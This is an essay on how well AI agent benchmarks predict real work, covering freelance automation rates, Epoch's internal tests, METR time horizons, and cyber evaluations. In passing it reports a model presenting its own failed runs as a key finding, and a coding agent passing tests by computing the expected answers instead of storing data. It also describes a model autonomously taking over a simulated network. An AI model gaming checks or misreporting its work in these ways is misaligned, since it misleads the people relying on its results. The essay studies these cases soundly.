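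The automation rate counts completed projects regardless of their price. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in 2025, but these were worth only 1.2% of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991) because it succeeded mainly on cheap ones. If Fable 5.2 also succeeded mainly on cheap projects, its share of the value will be below its automation rate of 41.3%.

Savings are harder still to estimate. Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure called "autoflation", the percentage fall in the cost of the whole set of projects when the cheapest successful method does each one:

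autoflation = 1 − (sum of the lowest successful cost for each project ÷ sum of the human costs)

Suppose a client has two $500 projects and an agent attempts each for $10, succeeding at one. The cheapest successful method costs $10 for one project and $500 for the other, so the total is $510 and autoflation is 49%. But the client doesn't know in advance which attempt will succeed. If checking each result costs $50, the client pays $20 for the attempts, $100 for the checks and $500 for a freelancer to do the failed project. The total is then $620 and the saving is 38%, assuming the client notices every failure.

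### Epoch AI's tests of its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work and judged the results itself, whereas freelance projects come from many clients, none of whom judges the agents' results. The idea began with one of Epoch AI's researchers, Anson Ho, who tried to hand parts of his job to agents. They failed every task he gave them. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, Ho recommends picking tasks that people do regularly and checking from time to time how much AI has improved at them.

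Epoch has since expanded this into a series called the Epoch Automation Reports. The October 2026 edition had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that six models each received about the same context as a new employee, along with their own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

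Epoch graded the results against rubrics based on what it expects of its staff. A score of 100% means Epoch would be content to automate the task. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria. Hong, Burnham and Bye explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of those results if a person had submitted them.

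The missing criteria can also be the most important ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them too few tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Most of the experiment might have been competent, but its conclusion was wrong. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style and still produced a chart too crowded to communicate much.

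A rubric score can be far from a completion rate. Suppose a task has ten necessary criteria, and an agent has the same independent chance of meeting each one.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 97% | 74% |

Real criteria aren't independent or equally hard, but the pattern explains why an agent can improve for a long time without finishing any tasks, then start finishing many after a small further gain. It also means that a rubric score of 65% can't be compared with Fable 5.2's automation rate of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The automation rate is the share of projects that were acceptable, while the 65% is an average over results that Epoch would not have accepted.

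Epoch removed one task, basic chart-making, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. This is unusually strong criterion evidence, since an employer relied on the model after judging its results. If the task had stayed as a twelfth task with a score of 100%, and every task counted equally, the leaders' average would have been about 68% instead of 65%. A test that drops tasks as agents master them is good at showing what remains difficult, but it will understate how much of the original work agents can do.

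### Two models that tie on the index

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including the two newest leaders. None met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models met a lower standard, the level Epoch would expect of a contractor, at analysing a data centre. The distinction is useful because an organisation normally checks a contractor's work before relying on it, so an agent might be worth using as a contractor well before it could replace an employee.

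GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against the employee standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale of general capability (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*). A buyer who looked only at the index would have expected the two models to do Epoch's work about equally well.

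In October, the Claude model, Fable 5.1, again did better on Epoch's own tasks than the index would suggest. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 166. Using an updated method that accounts for uncertainty, Epoch put the probability that GPT-6 Astra was more capable at 99%, but the two models tied on Epoch's tasks. The November and October comparisons aren't independent, because the newer models probably share many strengths and weaknesses with their predecessors, and Epoch's tasks and standards may suit one developer's models. Still, the repetition makes it less likely that the November result was luck.

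It's hard to say how much less likely, because the test has only 11 tasks. If the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap would have a standard error of about 7.5 points, and a 17-point gap would be fairly convincing. With a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error would be about 12 points and the evidence would be weak.

The 17-point gap suggests that similar scores on a general index are a poor reason to treat two leading models as interchangeable for a particular job. But the result compares only two models at the very top, where range restriction makes any index look worse. The index may predict work well across a wider range of ability. In October, for example, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) struggled even with well-defined tasks on which the leading closed models did best.

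The models also had weaknesses that short benchmark questions may not reveal. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, as Hong found, which is a reason to keep human graders.

Epoch's tasks have good content validity for the parts of Epoch's work they cover, because the people who chose them also do the work. They can't show how the models would perform at a law firm, a hospital, or even a research group with a different house style. The average also can't show what share of Epoch's working hours agents could take over, since 11 tasks in five areas aren't a sample of everyone's time. The same organisation chose the tasks, wrote the standards and graded the results, so a peculiarity in its taste would affect all three. A second employer running its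 own version with the same models would be a much better check than more tasks from Epoch.

### Tasks that OpenAI gives its own agents

Epoch set its tasks as a test, whereas OpenAI has published figures on tasks that its researchers give agents in the course of their work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

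These figures are closer to real use than any benchmark, because the researchers wanted the results. But they are uncertain, because the time a person would have needed has to be estimated when an agent did the task. Success is also harder to establish than on a benchmark with a fixed grader. A log can show whether a researcher stepped in, but it may not show that the researcher later abandoned the result, or used it and then found a mistake. A model that judges success from the logs may also be too generous to work like its own.

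The choice of tasks matters even more. Researchers have little reason to delegate something they expect an agent to get wrong, so the success rate on delegated tasks is probably higher than it would be on all tasks of the same length. Suppose a team has 100 tasks that each take two to four hours and delegates the 40 that look most suitable. If the agents complete 46% of those, they have done about 18 of the 100. The team can't tell how many of the other 60 the agents would have completed.

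The success rate can also hide progress if the team delegates more tasks because the agents have improved. If the team hands over 80 of its 100 tasks and the success rate stays at 46%, the agents complete about 37 tasks instead of 18.

The opposite error is to conclude that agents have improved when only the mix of tasks has changed. Suppose a company delegates two kinds of task, and its agents succeed at 79% of one and 25% of the other. If the easier kind grows from 20% to 40% of the delegated tasks, the overall success rate rises from about 36% to 47%. OpenAI's rise from 23% to 46% is large, and other evidence shows that agents were improving quickly, so a change in the mix is unlikely to explain all of it. To separate the two effects, the company could give each kind of task the same weight in both months, and assign agents a random sample of the tasks that researchers would otherwise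 keep for themselves.

The figures are most useful to OpenAI, which can see where its agents need supervision. Another company would have different code and tools, and people with less practice at delegating. Neither these figures nor METR's 2025 trial can validate a benchmark without separate results for several agents.

### How well work samples predict job performance in people

All these tests rely on the idea that a test resembling the job will predict performance on it. Psychologists have checked this by comparing human applicants' scores on work samples with later measures of their job performance, usually supervisors' ratings. The best-known summary is Schmidt and Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998), which drew on 85 years of research. Work samples had the highest validity coefficient of the methods it compared (0.54), just ahead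 of tests of general mental ability (0.51). Combining the two raised the coefficient to 0.63, so work samples had incremental validity over tests of mental ability.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered many of these estimates in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022). They argued that earlier researchers had overcorrected for range restriction, often by applying a correction suited to selected applicants to studies of existing employees. Their estimate for work samples, based on a later review from 2005, was 0.33, and their estimate for general mental ability was 0.31. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same job-related questions, had the highest estimate at 0.42, followed by tests of job knowledge at 0.40.

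If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a coefficient can be converted into the chance that the higher-scoring of two applicants is also the better worker:

chance = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

The chance that the higher scorer of two people also performs better on the job is about 68% for r = 0.54 and 61% for r = 0.33, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Either figure is useful to an employer who hires many people, but neither justifies replacing observation of someone's performance with a work sample. The 2022 estimates also count against the assumption that the test most like the job predicts performance best, because interviews predicted it better than work samples did, even though they resemble most jobs less.

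A realistic test might predict supervisors' ratings imperfectly for several reasons. It covers only a few hours of a job that lasts for years. Applicants try their hardest during the test, but the ratings also reflect whether people turn up on time, help their colleagues and keep trying when nobody is watching. As with the typists, the ratings may also be a poor criterion.

These coefficients can't be transferred to AI agents. Work samples have some advantages for testing agents that they lack for testing job applicants. An agent can attempt 240 projects, far more than any applicant would agree to, and it won't become bored or lazy after an employer starts using it. The Remote Labor Index also evaluates finished products, which resemble what a client buys much more closely than an applicant's test resembles several years of employment.

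Other differences between agents and human applicants make it harder to predict an agent's job performance from a test. A person who can design a good floor plan can usually also ask the client a sensible question, notice that a measurement is impossible and learn the firm's preferences within a few weeks. An employer can largely assume these abilities in a human applicant, but an agent may produce the floor plan and lack all of them. Developers can also train an agent on thousands of similar projects, and may change the model or harness soon after the test.

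The hiring coefficients also don't depend on the level of the scores, so even a high coefficient for agents wouldn't show that an agent scoring 41.3% will satisfy 41.3% of clients. A comparable study for agents would have to give perhaps 20 of them paid work from real clients for several months, then compare the agents' earlier scores with the share of work the clients accepted and how often the clients came back.

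## What each kind of evidence costs, and how to combine them

Giving 20 agents months of paid work would provide excellent criterion evidence, but few organisations could afford it. Most have to decide how much to spend on representative tasks, how much to spend on tracking real outcomes, and what to do when the results conflict.

### What a limited budget can buy

A team that can pay for 200 expert checks could check one result from each of 200 different tasks. The acceptance rate would have a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points, and the tasks could cover many kinds of work, but the team would miss faults that appeared months later. It could instead follow 20 results for half a year, checking each one ten times for bugs, complaints and repairs. That would catch late faults, but the standard error could reach 11 percentage points. A sensible compromise is to check most results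 once and follow a random few for longer.

A developer may release a new model before the real outcomes of the old one are known, but an early outcome can sometimes replace a late one. A support team might find that the share of tickets customers reopen within a week closely matches the share of customers who cancel within six months. The team would need to repeat this check occasionally, because a new agent might write replies that discourage people from reopening tickets without solving their problems.

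Publishing tasks lets outsiders find faults in them, as the SWE-bench audits showed, but it also lets developers train on them. Keeping tasks secret only partly solves this problem, because METR (2026) points out that developers can use any automatically gradable task for reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), so they can build many tasks that resemble the secret ones. To avoid any overstatement of real-world performance, benchmark designers would need more realistic tasks than AI companies use in training, which METR considers hard. Designers can also publish some tasks and keep the rest secret, as OpenAI did with GDPval, and compare agents' scores on the two sets.

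A test that never changes makes it easy to compare this year's agents with last year's, but the work it represents changes, and the best agents eventually pass nearly everything. Small choices in the analysis can then noticeably affect the results. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in its time-horizon estimates, the figures for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for older models changed less. Designers could replace perhaps a quarter of the tasks each year and run several agents on both versions to check whether a lower score reflects a harder test or a weaker agent.

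### Why a link may fail for the next generation

Even a strong correlation between a benchmark and a real outcome may not last. For example, a benchmark might test only whether code works, while a client accepts code only if it is also easy to maintain.

| Agent | Passes the tests | Share of passing work the client accepts | Accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older A | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Older B | 40% | 80% | 32% |
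| Older C | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Newer D | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Newer E | 92% | 50% | 46% |
| Newer F | 94% | 65% | 61% |

The benchmark ranks the older agents correctly, and multiplying their scores by 0.8 gives the right acceptance rates. The newer agents nearly always write working code, so they differ mainly in how easy that code is to maintain. Of the three newer agents, D has the lowest test score and the highest acceptance rate. Multiplying E's score by 0.8 would predict an acceptance rate of 74%, which is 28 points too high.

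A more capable agent may be better at finding shortcuts. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells the computer scientist Ion Stoica's example of a coding agent that made a simple database about six times faster. The database passed its tests but no longer stored any data. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the agent had written code that calculated the expected answers. A weaker agent that missed the pattern would have had to build a real database and would have scored lower.

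The relationship between scores and savings can change too, because people give better agents harder work. METR cautions that even if an agent needs human help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complex and take longer to fix.

### Correcting a cheap grader with a few real judgements

The best protection is to collect some real judgements for each new generation of agents. Suppose an automated grader passes 60% of an agent's results, but the client would accept only 40%. The typical error of an estimate (its root mean square error) combines bias and chance:

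typical error = √(bias² + variance)

With 400 automatically graded tasks, the bias is 0.2 and the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 400, or 0.0006. The typical error is √(0.2² + 0.0006), or about 20 percentage points, nearly all of it bias. With 40 tasks judged by the client, there is no bias and the variance is 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 40, or 0.006, so the typical error is about 8 points. The 40 client judgements therefore give a much more accurate estimate than the 400 automatic grades, and they would cost about $3,400 at OpenAI's estimate of $86 for an expert review of a GDPval result.

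The company can also use both. Let A be 1 if the automated grader passes a result and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be the client's verdict on the same scale. The company grades N tasks automatically, then obtains both verdicts on a separate random set of n tasks:

estimate = mean of A over the N tasks + mean of (Y − A) over the n tasks

variance = Var(A) ÷ N + Var(Y − A) ÷ n

On average, the estimate is 60% − 20% = 40%, the true value. If every disagreement is a false pass, Y − A is −1 for 20% of tasks and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. With 400 automated grades and 40 pairs of verdicts, the variance of the estimate is 0.0006 + 0.16 ÷ 40 = 0.0046, and the typical error is about 7 points.

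That is a modest gain, since the client could reach the same accuracy by judging 52 tasks instead of 40. A better grader would help more. If it passed 45% of results and its only errors were still false passes, the typical error would be about 4 points, which the client would need about 133 judgements to match without a grader. But a poor grader can make the combined estimate worse than the client's 40 judgements alone. If the grader wrongly passed 30% of results and wrongly failed another 10%, the bias would still be 20 points, but the combined estimate would have a typical error of almost 10 points.

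The company can reduce this risk by multiplying A by a weight between 0 and 1 in both parts of the estimate. It can also save judgements if it knows that the grader never fails good work. In that case, the client judges 40 random passes, and the company multiplies the grader's pass rate by the share of those passes that the client accepts.

| Method, if every disagreement is a false pass | Typical error |
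|---|---|
| 400 automated grades | 20.1 points |
| 40 real judgements | 7.7 points |
| Both, using the formula above | 6.8 points |
| Both, with the best weight on A (about 0.6) | 6.0 points |
| 400 automated grades and 40 real judgements of passes only | 4.8 points |

Survey statisticians call this approach double sampling, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1938. They take a cheap measurement of a large sample and an expensive one of a small part of it. If the 40 tasks came from the original 400, the typical error of the basic combined estimate would be 6.5 points. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same correction to predictions from a machine-learning model. Its confidence intervals may be wide when the predictions are poor, but they remain valid.

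All of these methods need a random sample of the same kind of work. If the client judges only results that are quick to review, the correction will be wrong for the rest. Old corrections, such as the 24-point gap from METR's maintainer study, can't replace new judgements. For example, if false passes were 20% of tasks for an old agent but 30% for a new one, subtracting 20 points from the new agent's pass rate would overstate its acceptance rate by 10 points.

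Each agent also needs its own correction, because the grader may inflate some agents' scores more than others'. If the company corrects two agents' scores separately, with 40 judgements each, the estimated difference between them has a typical error of nearly 10 points. Forty judgements per agent are therefore enough to show that an automated score is far too high, but not to rank two similar agents.

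### Buying an agent

For a company choosing an agent, a trial on its own work is the most useful evidence because it measures the outcome the company cares about. Public benchmarks can help with the shortlist. For example, an architecture firm could use the Remote Labor Index to rule out agents that fail almost every project.

Lorica recommends combining cheap automated tests with representative workloads, unexpected inputs and limited deployments. The company could draw 40 requests at random from the previous month, without removing the vague ones, and have staff judge the results without knowing which agent produced them.

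A trial of this size can be enough for a decision. In the earlier example, a person completed a task for $100, while an agent cost $5 per attempt and $30 to check. If the agent's success rate is p, it saves money when 5 + 30 + (1 − p) × 100 is below 100, so p must be above 35%. If the office accepts 24 of the 40 results, the success rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 45% to 75%, and the agent is very likely to save money. If the office accepted only 16, the interval would run from about 25% to 55%, which includes 35%, so it would be worth extending the trial.

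Forty tasks are too few to rule out rare but serious errors. Even if the agent makes none in all forty, the true rate could be as high as 7%. Lorica therefore advises companies to restrict the agent's permissions, require approval for important actions and have a way to reverse them.

### Forecasting progress

A government planning for changes in the labour market needs to know about agents that don't exist yet, so a trial can't help much. Forecasters often extend the trend in METR's time horizon instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people from one second to 30 hours. For example, picking out a particular type of file takes three seconds, and speeding up a financial program takes eight hours. Skilled professionals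 made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and the team estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no human results.

AI agents then attempted each task about eight times. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve relating its chance of success, p, to the time t that a person needs:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task, 80% for a half-hour task and 20% for an eight-hour task. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually much faster than people on tasks they complete. METR warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a company can hand over all tasks shorter than two hours. Some work requires a success rate of at least 98%, and measuring a 99% horizon would take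 about 300 varied tasks for each range of lengths.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They trust the trend more than any single model's figure, because choosing easier or harder tasks tends to move all the models' horizons together. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data and reached a similar conclusion. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

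A constant error matters less to a forecaster than to a buyer. If every horizon were ten times too long, a buyer who relied on them to delegate work would be badly misled. A forecast based on the trend would be about 3.3 doublings early, or 23 months at the original rate. An error that grows over time is more serious because it also makes the trend wrong.

Equal multiples of a time horizon may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

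### How well METR's tasks represent real work

The tasks in METR's original set are self-contained, come with clear instructions and can be graded by a program. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as much "cleaner" than most paid work. The human completion times also reflect people new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. When Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of METR's own coding issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

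Horizons also differ greatly between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond software. Compared with software, horizons were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because the models often misread the screen.

Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works, to test whether realistic complications matter. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at similar rates on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks. This is moderately good evidence that the trend isn't confined to the tidiest tasks. It is weaker evidence about ordinary jobs, because even the messier tasks were graded automatically and rarely involved other people. Kwa and colleagues say their results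 don't rule out much slower progress on the work needed to automate software engineers' jobs.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) report that METR now finds horizons doubling about every 3.6 months, faster than its earlier figures showed. Public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed these tasks because it had considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its earlier ones.

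Results were weaker where the work required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Progress on such work may be real but harder to measure. Epoch AI similarly found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers have focused their training.

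Data from inside AI companies also suggest caution. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's 80% horizon with the tasks that OpenAI's and Google's models completed at work. Naam derived the extrapolated horizons from a general capability index, so they aren't METR's own measurements. They were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the companies based their human completion times on staff who know the code, that could explain much of the gap.

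Naam's comparison of growth rates matters more for forecasting. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. Four months is short, and researchers may have started delegating harder work, but if the gap keeps growing, that would be a good reason not to apply METR's trend to real research.

Forecasts can also be too cautious. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March, Cotra considered this much too low because Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But the 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's November figure of 27 hours, though it comes from different tasks, is close to Cotra's original prediction. The time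 horizon helps estimate how quickly agents are improving at checkable software work. Using it to predict when agents will replace a profession requires separate evidence about that profession, including how well the tasks cover its O\*NET activities.

### Making safety decisions

It would be irresponsible to wait for an AI model to attack a power company to find out whether its test scores predicted the attack. Decisions about such risks therefore depend mostly on content evidence, meaning tests that represent the dangerous activity, and on proxies such as success against a simulated target.

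Popular benchmarks provide little of this evidence. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) is the source for Caban's report that the "entire public benchmark corpus" does not cover capabilities central to losing control of AI, such as evading human oversight. The paper's finding is much narrower than Caban's wording suggests.

Prandi and colleagues took 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies from the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, and used an AI model to classify 194,955 questions by which of these they tested. The model agreed well with human experts on a sample of 597 questions, with a chance-corrected κ of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. No question tested evading oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, or automated AI research.

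However, the questions came from only six benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and social bias. All six are question-and-answer tests, which are a poor way to find out whether an agent can copy itself or avoid being monitored. The team deliberately excluded coding benchmarks and included none for agents. Yet METR's public time horizon research already used RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks, so at least one public benchmark tested a capability for which the study found no coverage.

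Even the little coverage that Prandi and colleagues found was mostly superficial. They linked 844 questions to loss of control, but 813 of these were about "misalignment", and most of those tested knowledge of ethical theories. The study is good evidence that a high score on these six benchmarks shows almost nothing about loss of control, but it can't show that nobody tests for it. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies commission specialised, often confidential tests, but argue that the public can't use these to hold the companies to account. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's assessment. The company said it did this to remove information that could help other AI developers, which is a reasonable aim, but the redactions also prevent outsiders from checking METR's conclusions.

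The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a much more direct test of one danger. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes AISI's hardest simulated company network, which has stronger security than its earlier ones and no planted way to break in. Both Astra models took over the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's easier network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

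GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its true success rate under the same conditions is very likely to be above 74%. But no security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that public users face. The test is strong evidence that the model can find and exploit weaknesses on its own, but much weaker evidence of how often a real attack would succeed, since defenders might notice the intrusion and cut off access.

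### Whether to act on such evidence

The reason to act early is that waiting could be far more expensive than a false alarm. Suppose a company can improve its security for $200,000 and a serious breach would cost it $10 million. The improvement is worth paying for if it reduces the chance of a breach by more than 2 percentage points. The company can make that decision without knowing the exact success rate of an AI attack.

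Attackers can also try repeatedly. AISI put the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168. If defenders stopped 90% of attacks and attempts were independent, 20 attempts would cost about $3,400 and have an 88% chance of at least one success. This overstates the danger, because defenders who caught the first attempt would probably be better prepared for the next. Even so, a company shouldn't take much comfort from the absence of defenders in the test.

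Capabilities may also improve faster than researchers can gather evidence about them. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that models' time horizon on cybersecurity tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded even that projection. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, based on the latest test, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to reassess their resilience now.

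The argument against acting on every alarming result is that nobody has shown how well success on a simulated network predicts real breaches. Acting on them all would take money from ordinary security work, and restricting a model would also keep it from people who use it to find and fix weaknesses. Results on real systems are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 39% of hard challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but solved none of the most difficult ones.

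These objections are stronger against some measures than others. Fixing known weaknesses and limiting what accounts can access are useful even if AI attacks turn out to be rare, so AISI's result is enough reason to do both. Blocking a model's release has much larger downsides, so a regulator should first want tests with active defenders, the safeguards switched on and several different networks. But the regulator shouldn't treat a failed attack as proof of safety, because the same model might have succeeded with a better harness or a larger budget.
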